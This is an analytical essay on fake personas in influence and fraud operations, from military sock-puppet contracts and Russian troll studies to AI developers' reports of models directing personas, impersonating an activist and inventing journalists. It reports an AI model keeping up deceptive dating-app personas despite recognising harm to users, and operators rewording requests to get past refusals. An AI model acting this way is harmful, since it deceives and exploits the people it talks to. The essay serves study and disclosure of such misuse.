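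Common Dreams (2011), carrying a report from The Guardian, described the terms of a US military contract. One serviceman or woman would control up to 10 separate identities, each with a convincing background, history and supporting details. Up to 50 controllers would work at once, allowing at most 500 personas. Boing Boing's *US military launches Operation Sock Puppet* (2011) put the contract at $2.76 million, or about $5,500 per possible persona, excluding wages.

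The figure of 10 personas per operator reliably describes what the military ordered, but it is a maximum and doesn't show how many identities anyone ran in practice or how well. An operator running 10 personas in a 40-hour week would have four hours for each, including the time needed to remember who has said what to whom. According to *US military focuses on manipulation of social networking sites* (De Maesschalck, 2011), a spokesman for US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, said the technology supported blogging on foreign-language sites. The languages included Arabic, Farsi, Urdu and Pashto, so each operator presumably also needed to write one of them well.

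Researchers later described in Lawfare a covert pro-American network that had emerged by 2017 and used fake personas and sham news sites. They could not establish a strong connection between it and Central Command's openly acknowledged sites, so the network isn't good evidence of what the 2011 contract delivered.

In February 2023, undercover journalists exposed "Team Jorge", a group of Israeli contractors with many more fake profiles. Its software, Advanced Impact Media Solutions (AIMS), controlled more than 30,000, according to The Guardian (2023). One profile, "Canaelan", appeared to be a blond man from Sheffield who tweeted about basketball, Taylor Swift and the price of a KitKat. D+C, a development magazine, gives a similar total for 2022 across platforms including Facebook, Instagram and Amazon.

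Team Jorge's figure of 30,000 profiles is a less reliable measure of personas than Ntrepid's figure. Team Jorge was selling its services, so it had good reason to exaggerate. It also claimed to have manipulated 33 presidential elections, 27 of them successfully. Without a count of operators, we can't calculate how many personas each one ran. A profile with a photograph and some tweets about football may never have exchanged a message with anyone. D+C describes the software as a way to flood platforms with posts and comments, which takes far less attention per account than running the Mia Ash persona did.

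So the only usable ratio for deep personas is a contractual maximum of 10 per operator. If a language model let one operator keep up 100 real friendships, that would be ten times the maximum. Running 30,000 accounts that nobody talks to might not be an advance, because Team Jorge may already have done that with one operator.

### Measured effects of the Russian accounts

Researchers have carefully measured the effects on ordinary people of only one of these campaigns. Eady and colleagues studied 1,496 Americans who answered surveys in April and October 2016 and shared their Twitter account details. After the election, the polling firm asked them whether and how they had voted. The researchers collected all the posts made over eight months by the accounts these people followed, about 1.2 billion, and picked out those from accounts that Twitter had identified as Russian. They checked whether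 people with more Russian posts in their feeds had changed their views more between the first survey and the last.

The Russian posts reached many people, but very unevenly. An estimated 63% of American Twitter users, or about 32 million people, had at least one in their feeds. Among survey respondents, 1% accounted for 70% of the exposures, and 10% accounted for 98%. In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent's feed contained about 4 Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. People who called themselves strong Republicans had roughly nine times as many Russian posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents. The campaign was therefore mostly reaching people who already supported Donald Trump, the candidate it favoured.

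Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in policy views, perceived polarisation or voting. A small study can miss a real effect, so they also tested how large an effect their data could rule out. For 17 of 18 attitude measures, they could exclude anything above 0.2 standard deviations, which researchers usually call small. For voting, they estimated that exposure had changed support for Trump by −0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from −1.15 to 0.78. The upper end is about the same as Trump's 0.77-point margin in Wisconsin. The data therefore don't strictly exclude an effect large enough to matter in a close state, although Hillary Clinton would have needed other states too, and the best estimate is a slight decrease in Trump's support.

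"Exposure" means that a post was in someone's feed, not that the person read it. Exposure was also not random, so people who received many posts differed from those who did not. Comparing each person with their earlier self only partly corrects for these differences.

Bail and colleagues came closer to studying contact with IRA accounts. They surveyed 1,239 Republicans and Democrats who used Twitter at least three times a week, in October and again in November 2017, and used Twitter's list of IRA accounts to find those who had interacted with them. Interaction was not significantly associated with any of the six outcomes they measured, which included feelings about the other party, willingness to have its members as colleagues or in-laws, and political ideology.

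The main comparison was of just 44 respondents who first interacted with an IRA account between the two surveys with 1,106 who never had. In all, 19% of respondents had interacted with one at some point. By a simple calculation, groups of that size would reliably reveal only differences of at least about 0.4 standard deviations, though the statistical controls may lower that threshold somewhat. That would be a very large effect for a few tweets. Eady and colleagues cite field research in which targeted political adverts shifted views by about 0.01 standard deviations.

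To include more people who had interacted with IRA accounts, Bail and colleagues used other surveys of the same people between February 2016 and April 2018. This gave them 213 people who had interacted at least once, 110 at least twice and 67 at least three times. They again found no significant effect, even when they counted only direct engagement. However, the only outcome available for that longer period was a five-point scale of political ideology, which they acknowledge may be harder to shift than some of the other outcomes.

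### From a tweet to a friendship

The Bail and Eady studies both tested something close to broadcasting. In the Bail study, "interaction" included liking or retweeting an IRA post, following an IRA account, or having a friend who mentioned one, none of which requires the persona to reply. Interactions with IRA accounts made up, on average, 0.1% of these people's liking, mentioning and retweeting on Twitter. In the Eady study, most exposure came through retweets by other users, so respondents often received the posts without having chosen to follow the persona.

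Neither study could have detected a small number of friendships. Suppose, for illustration, that Russian personas had held long private conversations with 5,000 of the roughly 51 million Americans on Twitter. A random sample of 1,496 users would contain 0.15 of those people on average, so it would most likely contain none, and the survey results would be the same even if every friendship had changed a vote.

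There is a little evidence about people the accounts contacted directly. *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds* cites a working paper on Twitter users contacted by automated IRA accounts. Those users' behaviour changed afterwards, including their tone and how often they tweeted. But the working paper presents this as a correlation, and people who get into political exchanges with strangers may already be changing their behaviour.

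The null results undermine any inference directly from millions of views to changed votes, and an AI operation that only posts more of the same should expect a similar result. They also fit what political scientists find about campaigning generally. Bail and colleagues cite an analysis of 49 field experiments on campaign contact in which the average effect on voters' choices was zero. Even personal contact, such as a conversation with a canvasser, can't be assumed to persuade. Those conversations are brief, though, and the voter knows what the canvasser wants. Months of friendly messages from someone with no apparent agenda might work differently, but these studies don't estimate how much.

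Votes and opinions may also be the wrong outcomes to measure. The contacts in the four campaigns gave the operators articles, bylines, protests and possibly access to a company's network. Peace Data could use Delaney without changing any of his opinions, because it was paying him to write what he already believed.

Eady and colleagues also raise the possibility that the Russian campaign had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had worked. Doubts about whether the 2016 election was legitimate persisted for years. A persona can contribute to such doubts after it is exposed, and perhaps because it was exposed.

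### Labour, language, consistency and error

The personas' activity depended on the working hours of the people who ran them. Lacusta tweeted only from Monday to Friday and within a shift of roughly eight hours, which suggests an employee with office hours. The IRA's output also dropped on Russian holidays, as the title of *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays* indicates. Staff could still maintain several convincing profiles when the work was mostly preparation, though keeping up hundreds of conversations would have been much harder. Gulf News' *Iranian cyber criminal group at other end of ‘honey pot’* reports that the group behind Mia Ash had created 25 fake LinkedIn profiles in 2015, many with 500 or more connections.

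Language was a persistent problem for the Russian operators, and each solution had drawbacks. One early Peace Data headline contained the word "reduse". Lacusta's Facebook posts mostly quoted the articles they linked to, perhaps to avoid such mistakes. Earlier IRA-linked operations had copied text from real users or employed activists in Ghana to write posts. Hiring freelancers gave Peace Data fluent English, but, as Nimmo and colleagues point out, it also created witnesses who could describe how the operation worked. A language model can provide fluent English without creating such witnesses, which may matter more to operators than saving on wages, though a model that runs on its developer's own service leaves records there.

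Some operators took too little care to keep their personas consistent. One of the Badani commentators appeared as a man in one biography and a woman in another. Peace Data's English editor-in-chief had two Facebook friends, one of whom was Lacusta. Mia Ash's job description was almost identical to a real photographer's. Operators also avoided situations they could not control. When Reuters asked questions after the takedown, a supposed Peace Data editor replied by email but refused a phone or video call. Software could keep a biography consistent more easily than a tired employee, if someone gives it a coherent one and it retrieves the right details.

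Operator error did the most damage in the Badani case, and much of it had nothing to do with conversation. The commentators fooled dozens of editors, but whoever set up their two websites registered both on the same day and connected them to the same Analytics account. Mia Ash's operators also made a mistake that better writing would not have prevented when they reused malicious software from a failed attack on the same organisation.

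## AI developers' reports: accounts whose conduct a model directs

When an operator uses a commercial language model, every instruction and draft passes through the developer's servers. This leaves a different trace from the website registrations and reused software that exposed earlier personas. Anthropic and OpenAI have published descriptions of what they found. These are some of the best evidence so far that models direct what personas do, though each company sees only part of an operation and chooses which operations to describe.

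### What a developer can and cannot see

An AI developer can read an operation's planning in the operators' requests to its model. Anthropic found that operators had asked Claude to write manuals, target databases, persona systems and even employment contracts. Operators are also often frank about their purpose. The operator in Bangladesh wrote that "no one knows the news is fake", and outside investigators rarely get such direct evidence of intent.

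Developers see much less of what happens after posting. They can search the internet for text that matches the model's output, which works for a tweet but not for a private message. This could seriously limit the study of personas that build relationships, except when the model itself holds the conversation. The other person's replies then have to reach the model as prompts, so the developer receives both sides. A developer may therefore know more about an account that converses through its model than about one whose posts a person copies and pastes. However, Anthropic's influence cases do not quote any of these conversations.

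Operators' own words can also mislead. OpenAI cautions in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) that its main evidence about the scale of two scams was what the scammers typed. It also notes that operators may use different companies' models for different parts of the work, in which case no single developer sees all of it.

The published cases were selected, so they don't show how common model-directed personas are. Anthropic describes its 2026 cases as its most notable and novel ones, not as typical misuse. In *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025), it said it had picked examples that clearly illustrated emerging trends, but also called them representative of broader patterns. To estimate how common these personas are, we would need to know how many operations the companies found in total and have some idea of how many they missed. Chance also affects which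 operations are found, since Anthropic found the Kenyan operator only after a tip from OpenAI.

The table lists four influence cases roughly in order of how much the model did, followed by two Chinese operations for comparison. The levels are judgements based on the published evidence, and the companies assigned the Breakout categories.

| Case | What the model did | Level | Breakout category |
|---|---|---|---|
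| Kenyan political posts | Wrote posts in batches | 3 | One |
| Malaysian election platform | Built the software behind about 1,000 accounts and rewrote news articles | 1 for the accounts, 3 for the news site | Two |
| Influence-as-a-service network, 2025 | Chose whether each persona liked, shared, commented or ignored | 4 | None given |
| Activist impersonation linked to the MEK | Conversed with a real activist's contacts | 5 in part | Two |
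| Chinese "cyber special operations" | Edited staff reports; other models reportedly helped with content | Mostly 1 | None given |
| "Data Center Bandwagon" | Wrote comments and edited images | 3 | None given |

### A copywriter in Kenya and an engineer in Malaysia

The Kenyan operator used Claude as a copywriter, often asking it to make draft tweets sound like spontaneous remarks by ordinary people. According to Anthropic, the posts praised the energy minister, Opiyo Wandayi, for stopping a rise in electricity prices and claimed that the opposition coalition was breaking apart ahead of the 2027 election. The operator used the same template to advertise shops, with a link in every fifth post. Anthropic found no evidence of government involvement, though it thinks the operator was plausibly aligned with the ruling coalition. The campaign did not spread beyond fake accounts and local influencers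 on one platform.

Better writing probably would not have brought these operations a larger audience. In a network linked to Rybar, a Russian Telegram channel with about 1.4 million subscribers, one user generated seven tweets from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. The most popular got more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least popular got 57 on an account with 827. OpenAI concludes that follower counts probably mattered more than AI authorship. Six tweets is a small sample, and the accounts may have differed in other ways, but views varied by a factor of over 2,600 among tweets that the same model wrote from the same prompt.

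The platform aimed at Malaysia was a much larger system. Anthropic linked it to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, an Istanbul technology company that sold access to it. Anthropic published no reply from the company. The platform used census data and millions of voter records to target all 222 parliamentary constituencies, focusing on race, religion and royalty. It also managed more than 1,000 fake accounts on X, each with a warm-up routine.

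Claude wrote code for this system, including the dashboards on which the operators tracked likes and views. When Claude refused some requests, the operators negotiated milder wording and kept building towards the same capability. But Anthropic doesn't describe Claude choosing what the accounts did or talking to anyone through them. On the published evidence, the accounts were disposable and had some artificial history, which places them at level 1. Malaysia Pulse, the platform's fake news site, reaches level 3 because a model rewrote its articles. An outside observer could easily mistake a thousand accounts with an elaborate control panel for AI personas, even if the operators used the model mainly for programming.

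The operators' own dashboards recorded figures in the millions for one senior official's account. Because the system generated fake views, these figures are an unreliable measure of real ones. Anthropic found no sign that the content had spread into real communities.

### The 2025 network: choosing what each persona does

In April 2025, Anthropic described a commercial service that used Claude to run over 100 personas on X and Facebook for clients in several countries. Each persona had its own political alignment. Claude decided whether a persona should like, share, comment on or ignore other users' posts, based on the client's political aims. It also wrote replies in the appropriate language, wrote prompts for image generators and evaluated the resulting images.

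This meets the test for level 4. The option to ignore a post may matter more than it seems, because real users scroll past most of what they see, and an account that responds to everything looks automated.

It is less clear whether the network also reached level 5. The news site Candid.Technology reports that the operation tracked each persona's attributes and past engagement, and had the accounts respond with humour or sarcasm when someone accused them of being bots. So the accounts were at least prepared for short exchanges with strangers. But a record of a persona's activity is different from a memory of the people it interacted with, and neither detail shows Claude using one conversation with a person to inform the next.

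The personas engaged with "tens of thousands" of real accounts, but the contact may have been slight. If the total was 30,000 and no account was approached twice, 100 personas would have engaged with an average of 300 people each. Some of that engagement may have been a single like that the other person never noticed. Anthropic doesn't report how many people replied, or how many did so more than once, which would help show whether any relationships formed.

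The operator sought sustained engagement in support of moderate political views rather than viral content, and none of the content went viral. This is roughly the strategy a patient operator would choose under the earlier cost model. Anthropic gives no Breakout category in its summary, but activity on both X and Facebook would suggest at least Category Two under Nimmo's definitions.

It is also unclear how much work people still did. *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's tests of its Mythos Preview model, reports that the model was more capable than earlier ones but still needed substantial human direction for most steps and could not manage personas and networks effectively by itself. The version with full safety training refused the tasks from the start. The 2025 network ran on an older model, so people probably did a good deal of work that Anthropic's short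 description leaves out. The result may not hold for newer models such as Anthropic's Mythos 5.

### The agent that impersonated an activist

The agent that posed as an Iranian activist is the closest documented match to a relationship-building AI persona. Anthropic links the operation to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK), an opposition movement in exile, and its political wing, the National Council of Resistance of Iran (NCRI).

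The operators worked through a shared AI agent platform called "Viktor". Each workspace had its own memory files, which let the agent keep producing content without a person directing every session. One operator loaded the MEK's founding doctrine into memory for others to reuse. People still supervised the work. A committee approved material, and content correctors passed it up to managers.

At least four of the people running the campaign worked for official NCRI media. The operators' accounts did not share infrastructure or show visible signs of coordination, but the operators followed the same playbook in every workspace. Anthropic thinks their tasks were probably assigned centrally, but it could not verify how much control the MEK's leadership had.

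The agent impersonated the activist through a clone of their personal Telegram account, and the contacts it talked to included people inside Iran. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise that AI was involved.

In the cost model, this persona's waiting period *w* is close to zero, because the agent took over trust that a real person had earned. The case is therefore weak evidence that software can earn trust from strangers. In one respect, though, impersonating a real person is harder than inventing one. The agent could learn from the activist's posts how he wrote and argued, but probably not what he and a friend had said in private.

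The operators also scraped more than 500 social media channels to collect information about people in Iran, whom they grouped by city, age, occupation, political alignment and arrest history. Their dossiers on particular people drew on about 52,000 archived messages. Anthropic describes these messages as coming "from these conversations", which could mean the scraped channels or the agent's own chats. If they came from the chats, the operation had a record of what individual contacts had told the false activist, but that would not show that the agent used the record in later conversations.

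Anthropic describes one occasion when the operators used the trust they had taken over, sending a fabricated breaking-news headline from the impersonation accounts to more than 30 contacts at once. As the reply to the sceptics predicted, they used conversation to distribute content, though on a very small scale. Anthropic doesn't say whether anyone believed the headline or passed it on. The title of its case study also refers to recruitment inside Iran, but the text doesn't identify anyone the agent recruited. The wider network also used coordinated Instagram accounts and AI-generated presenters made to look like average Iranians.

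Anthropic calls the activist's account "AI-assisted" but doesn't say whether a person checked messages before they went out. It also doesn't say how long the conversations lasted, so we can't tell whether the agent kept up any relationship for weeks or months.

Neither the MEK nor the NCRI appears to have answered these findings in public. The closest to a reply is Aslani (2026), *Responsible Statecraft’s selective attack on Iran’s opposition conceals Tehran’s AI operations*, published on a website whose coverage favours the MEK. Responding to a magazine article about the case, Aslani argues that such allegations can overshadow the Iranian government's own documented activities. On the NCRI's website, Kia (2026), in *Iran’s Propaganda Machine Has Found a New Tool*, wrote about a different operation, an Iran-based campaign that OpenAI had exposed. It is one of the two cases involving fake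 journalists and a think tank in Al-Monitor's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). Tehran's operations are real, but they have no bearing on whether Anthropic is right about this case.

Operators can also use memory files for a persona that assists them internally and has no contact with the public. In the operation that Anthropic linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates, the operator maintained an AI persona called "Deadshot", with a doctrine file that gave Claude the same mission across hundreds of sessions. Deadshot helped the operator produce briefings, testimony and target lists, and Anthropic doesn't describe it talking to anyone else.

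In a case from Syria, an operator whom Anthropic considers aligned with the Chinese government wanted informants on Uyghur units in the Syrian army but could not speak Arabic. Claude drafted messages in Syrian dialect, translated the replies as they arrived, and played an expert who checked whether the deception was convincing. The operator kept this up for several days and offered payment for information. This was espionage, like the Mia Ash case, and belongs at level 3 because a person directed the approach. Unlike Mia Ash's operators, who needed good English, this operator could attempt something similar without speaking the target's language. Anthropic doesn't report that anyone agreed to inform.

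### Chinese operations that relied on staff

OpenAI learned of a much more labour-intensive approach from a user linked to Chinese law enforcement, who mostly asked ChatGPT to polish status reports on what they called "cyber special operations". One report claimed that 300 operators in a single province were working on influence operations, and others mentioned similar teams elsewhere. OpenAI infers a national effort with at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. The teams reportedly used AI, mainly open-weight models on their own computers, for monitoring, profiling, translation and writing.

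In mid-October 2025 the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, the Japanese politician who soon became prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later the user asked it to edit a status report on a campaign that closely followed the plan. OpenAI searched for a hashtag from the report and found small numbers of matching posts on several platforms. One YouTube video had four views. The refusal had not prevented the operation, and OpenAI learned of it only because the user asked ChatGPT to edit the report.

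These teams produced a great deal, but most of it reached few people. By the user's count, one unit had made over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of those posts (under 0.3%) received over 300 shares or comments.

The operations against individual dissidents may have had more effect. Staff spread a fake obituary and gravestone photographs for Jie Lijian, an activist who was still alive, and OpenAI found an account that had posted such an obituary in August 2023. The user also claimed that some targets had posted less or given up after sustained harassment. OpenAI couldn't verify every claim but thinks they should be taken seriously. A large staff with disposable accounts can frighten a few people into silence without detailed personas, because this doesn't require the targets' trust.

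A second Chinese team planned long-lasting personas. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes the "Data Center Bandwagon" campaign, which OpenAI thinks a private Chinese technology company ran for provincial government clients. Posing as Americans, the operators used ChatGPT to write comments blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. They also posed as Chinese immigrants in the United States, including students, mothers and clerks, and generated messages encouraging a YouTuber to have a former Chinese police officer talk about American policy failures, in an apparent attempt to reach the YouTuber's audience.

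A work report that the team uploaded called for "real, trustworthy and daily life personas" on Facebook that would post about lifestyle and current affairs, interact with one another, and last a long time. The plan reads like a specification for deep personas, but as described it doesn't have a model choosing actions or remembering people, and OpenAI doesn't show any accounts that carried it out. The comments that OpenAI could trace came from likely inauthentic accounts on X, which supports level 3. OpenAI found no meaningful breakout. It rated a related campaign about technology and tariffs Category One but didn't rate this one separately.

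### Why fraud seems to be ahead

The same developers have found automated relationships on a much larger scale in fraud. Anthropic describes a Chinese app studio that ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, the apps used over 4,700 AI personas to talk to at least 25,000 people, and Claude produced about 2.36 million messages. That averages roughly five people per persona and at most 94 messages per person. Typing all the messages by hand, at one a minute, would have taken about 350 people working eight hours every day.

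The personas had instructions never to admit they were automated. They moved each user through a fixed sequence of conversational stages, and the system tracked which users had become suspicious. The personas probably belong at level 5, though Anthropic doesn't say exactly what information they kept from earlier days. Claude couldn't make video calls or follow users back on social media, so the studio also mixed real people into the feed to do both, about one for every three AI personas. The calls and follows made the apps look authentic.

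A developer could easily miss this kind of deception even if it read every message. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and no single exchange showed how the studio made money. In a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, Claude's reasoning identified the harm, including when users disclosed serious illness or acute distress, but Claude still stayed in character.

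In a scam that OpenAI calls "Date Bait", software handled the first contact, and people were closely involved once large sums were at stake. The scam, which very likely operated from Cambodia, used social media adverts to send Indonesian men to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist. The chatbot passed the men to Telegram, where staff using ChatGPT took over alongside further automation. A "mentor" then pressed them to pay for a series of tasks. OpenAI thinks the scam was likely defrauding hundreds of people a month.

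Fraud operations have several advantages over political ones. People who open a dating app or click on an escort advert already want to talk to a stranger, whereas a political persona has to find a reason to start the conversation. The dating studio owned its apps, so no independent platform policed the accounts on them. Its users paid to keep messaging, so a persona made money by keeping someone talking, while a political persona still has to turn the conversation into a vote, a repost or a favour.

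Fraudsters also get faster feedback than people building political friendships, because payments show within days whether an approach works. They lose less when they fail, since a dating persona that bores most of its matches can still make money from the rest. An agent posing as a known activist could lose a whole circle of contacts if one of them became suspicious and warned the others.

Some of the gap may exist because political personas are harder to detect than those used for fraud. Fraud victims can see that their money is gone, but someone who befriends a political persona may never learn that it was fake. The dating studio sent millions of messages through a commercial service, where Anthropic could count them. A political operator with a few hundred valuable contacts could run an open-weight model on a private computer without either company having a record of it.

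## AI developers' reports: invented journalists, experts and think tanks

Some personas reach an existing audience through an editor, a school official or a diplomat instead of building their own. These gatekeepers decide what gets published, taught or heard, so convincing one of them may help an operator more than gaining thousands of followers. Between August and October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic described four operations that sought this kind of access by inventing journalists, experts and research bodies, or by using the names of real ones.

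### A research centre run by "Mia Clark"

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, covers two of the four. OpenAI named the first "Dark Clark". Its operators worked from Russia and targeted Argentina, Bolivia, Ecuador, Peru and other Latin American countries. They mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation there, though some of their work seemed designed to influence politics in Argentina and Bolivia.

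The Russian operators appear to have controlled the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America and on India's relations with the region. Lautman (2026), in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*, describes how they used the fake name Mia Clark to hire, pay and direct researchers, who interviewed experts and wrote reports. OpenAI concluded that the researchers did not know they were working for Russians. It found more than 60 articles from the centre, many of them original research.

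Clark asked more of her contacts than the editors of Peace Data had asked of their freelancers, since her staff took both a salary and regular instructions from an invented person. But the published accounts don't describe ChatGPT writing her messages or retaining what her employees had told her. She is probably closest to a deep persona run by a person (level 2), although nobody has published the staff records that would settle it.

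The benefit to the operators is unclear, because articles about the Indian diaspora do little harm to Ukraine. They may have been building a respectable institution to use later. If so, the centre was still in the waiting period described in the earlier cost model, and the operators were paying real salaries on top of the cost of the persona.

### The schools in Lima

Dark Clark's widest reach came from a different scheme. The operators reported that in May 2026 they used an email address that appeared to belong to Lima's regional education authority to tell schools to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. They said that some schools complied and sent back photographs, and that they then placed stories about the events in Peruvian and Polish media.

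One Polish article prompted a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament to suggest banning people who professed support for Bandera from entering Poland. OpenAI rated the operation Category Five, and it was the first operation at that level that the company had disrupted, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

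The press articles and the politician's reaction are public, and NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) cites a Peruvian outlet, Extra, which reported that one such school event took place. The evidence is weaker for the number of schools involved and for the operators' part in getting the stories published, which seem to rest mainly on what the operators told their superiors. They also took credit for events they had nothing to do with, so they could have read about a school event and claimed it. That seems unlikely, since a school in Lima had little reason to celebrate Bandera unprompted, but their reports alone don't rule it out.

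The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write those reports, and also to translate and edit material. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, adds that ChatGPT wrote audio scripts and fake documents meant to look like leaks. Some of this material reached the internet, and some of the false claims spread widely enough that fact-checkers and officials publicly rejected them. But people did the hiring and the research, and in most cases OpenAI did not see the operators using its models to create campaign content.

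The operators' habit of claiming credit also makes them harder to identify. They told their superiors they were behind a false story that Argentina's president had bought Cartier collars for his dogs, and behind graffiti attacking him in Buenos Aires. Investigators had previously linked both to Politology, a Russian influence organisation that grew out of the network of Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late founder of the Wagner mercenary group. Either Politology ran Dark Clark, or the operators were taking credit for Politology's work. Lautman notes that OpenAI could not determine whether the same organisation was responsible.

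### Seven invented journalists

The second operation, "Bogus Bylines", ran from Iran and sent articles to editors under the names of seven invented Western journalists. OpenAI found almost 100 articles that about a dozen outlets had published or syndicated between July 2025 and October 2026, more of them after the war between the United States and Iran began. OpenAI thought the activity looked like a campaign for hire but could not identify the company or the client.

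OpenAI did not name the outlets, but reporters found several of them. NPR cites an NBC News count of at least 21 articles by four of the invented authors in Middle East Monitor, a British site that has since removed their author pages. The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI: Iran made fake journalists to send global media anti-US, Israel hoaxes* (2026) lists articles by "Ericka Feusier" on Eurasia Review, Common Dreams and IA Forum, and one by "Noah Lamington" in International Policy Digest. International Policy Digest had also published articles by at least two personas from the "Raphael Badani" network in 2019.

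A persona called "Ervin B. Hoskins" posted in a community section of Daily Kos, an American progressive site. Anyone can sign up to post in that section, and staff do not review posts before publication. The count of almost 100 articles is therefore a weaker measure of how many editors the personas fooled than it seems, and syndication may inflate it further.

The operators used ChatGPT for more of the campaign work here than in Dark Clark. It improved long English articles, wrote pitches to editors, drafted internal reports and generated batches of social media comments in English and Persian. Of these, the pitches matter most for a persona that seeks trust, because a pitch is usually the first thing an editor reads. Still, a person seems to have chosen the outlets and sent the messages, and nothing published so far describes the model handling later correspondence. On this evidence, the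 false journalists belong at level 3.

Darren Linvill of Clemson University told NPR that an Iranian operation would have struggled much more a few years ago to produce writing that legitimate outlets would publish. That is plausible for Iranian operators, but the Badani network placed a similar number of articles in about a year, before operators had models that could write them. The Iranian campaign took some 15 months and reached about a quarter as many outlets. It used fewer personas, though, and each of its seven placed about 14 articles, compared with about five for each Badani persona. Without staff numbers, we can't tell whether that difference reflects any labor saved by AI.

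OpenAI rated the articles Category Four and the comments Category Two. One outlet that carried the articles had nearly 2 million followers on Facebook, about 355,000 on X and more than 544,000 on Instagram, though these figures don't show how many people read the articles. The outlets were mostly small or medium-sized, so Category Four looks a little high if "mainstream media" means outlets like the Los Angeles Times, which was Nimmo's example.

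A quick check would have exposed some of the personas. Hoskins's biography described him as an American freelance writer. But Instagram's transparency information placed his account in Iran, and X's showed that his account there connected through an Android app from West Asia, according to Al-Monitor.

### Experts who had never heard of their institute

Unlike Mia Clark's centre, which hired real researchers, the International Burke Institute simply listed famous ones. Its website described an "expert community" based in Israel that included Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), published in August, traced much of the institute's social media promotion to ChatGPT accounts that very likely originated in Russia.

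OpenAI checked 36 articles linked to the institute's experts and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere online. The site attributed some to the wrong people. A paper by Yunas Samad, an emeritus professor at Bradford, appeared under the name of a professor at Nottingham. Another, by three researchers at the Migration Policy Institute, appeared under the name and photograph of Kate Howell, an Australian professor of food chemistry. OpenAI suggests that the operators wanted genuine scholarship while hiding its source. In Howell's case, they may instead have confused her with Kate Hooper, one of the paper's real authors.

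Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*, found that two of the listed experts had died before the institute existed. Susan Ariel Aaronson, a George Washington University professor whose article the site had posted, said she had no association with the institute and called the situation "really disturbing". Brandt, in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, found at least three current or former Council on Foreign Relations experts on the list, none of whom had heard of it.

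The institute also published a "sovereignty index" that rated Russia favourably and Western countries poorly. ChatGPT wrote neither the index reports nor the articles. An article about Germany called its governing parties "the Svetofor coalition", from the word for "traffic light" in Russian and several other Slavic languages, which suggests machine translation from one of them.

The operators instead used ChatGPT to write posts promoting the institute on X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram. They also had it design logos for a dozen Telegram channels and write replies to real Substack users, typically asking them to follow the institute's channel. OpenAI doesn't report any exchange that went beyond a reply. The posts got few views and the official accounts had few subscribers, but the Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI put the whole operation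 at the lower end of Category Three.

After Le Monde reported OpenAI's findings, the institute issued a statement defending its legitimacy as a think tank. It argued that third parties' use of its publications or index was not in itself evidence of "cooperation, coordination, funding, or a common underlying purpose". This argument has some merit, since anyone can promote a website, and OpenAI says it cannot determine how the institute, the Russian operators and a handful of people in Israel who may have represented it were related.

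But the argument doesn't explain the copied papers or the experts who never agreed to appear. Brandt also points out that no individual signed the statement and that it did not address UNICEF's denial that it was the institute's partner. After OpenAI published its findings, the site listed a new author, Kate Hooper, for the migration article.

Meta, acting on information from OpenAI, found that the operators had also tried to post fabricated papers by fictitious authors on genuine sites that host academic research. If other researchers cited such a paper, it could keep lending credibility to the operation long after a platform had removed the social media accounts.

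### Testimony for the Human Rights Council

The operation that Anthropic links "with high confidence" to United Arab Emirates (UAE) government officials targeted a much smaller and more powerful audience. One operator used Claude in a campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement, and against UN investigators who had criticised the UAE's conduct in the war in Sudan.

The operator created a front NGO using a real organisation's identity and published state-written human rights reports under its name. Anthropic describes the copied organisation as Swiss in one place and Sudanese in another, so there may have been two. Claude also wrote complete testimony for two named people to deliver at the 62nd session of the UN Human Rights Council, with instructions that neither speech mention the UAE. The aim was to present material that served one side in the war to the Council as if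 it came from independent local witnesses.

It is unclear whether the Council heard the testimony. In its list of general trends, Anthropic refers to ghost-written testimony "delivered in a live UN Human Rights Council session", but in its account of the case it says it cannot confirm that any of the testimony reached its intended audience. The account of the case is more specific and more cautious, so it is safer to rely on. Anthropic also doesn't say whether the two speakers knew who had written their words. They might have been deceived, like Mia Clark's researchers, or willing participants.

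The operator also profiled 18 members of the European Parliament and prominent journalists, and compiled dossiers on UN critics of the UAE. These look like preparation for approaching or discrediting gatekeepers, but Anthropic doesn't report that anyone used the material. A network of about 300 fake influencer accounts amplified the campaign. An internal document called the network's "independence" its "greatest strategic asset". On 4 June 2026, accounts on X posted near-identical graphics under the same hashtag, which suggests they were not independent.

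Anthropic's account includes no reply from the UAE government. The attribution rests partly on a file in which the operator named senior officials as the work's intended recipients. The file is good evidence of whom the operator meant to serve, but Anthropic has not published enough for an outsider to judge whether those officials commissioned the work.

### Did relationships bring the widest reach?

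These cases suggest that operations spread furthest when they have relationships with real intermediaries. Among the 30 covert operations OpenAI has exposed in two and a half years, those that got material into real media outlets also tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts, according to Bot Mutiny.

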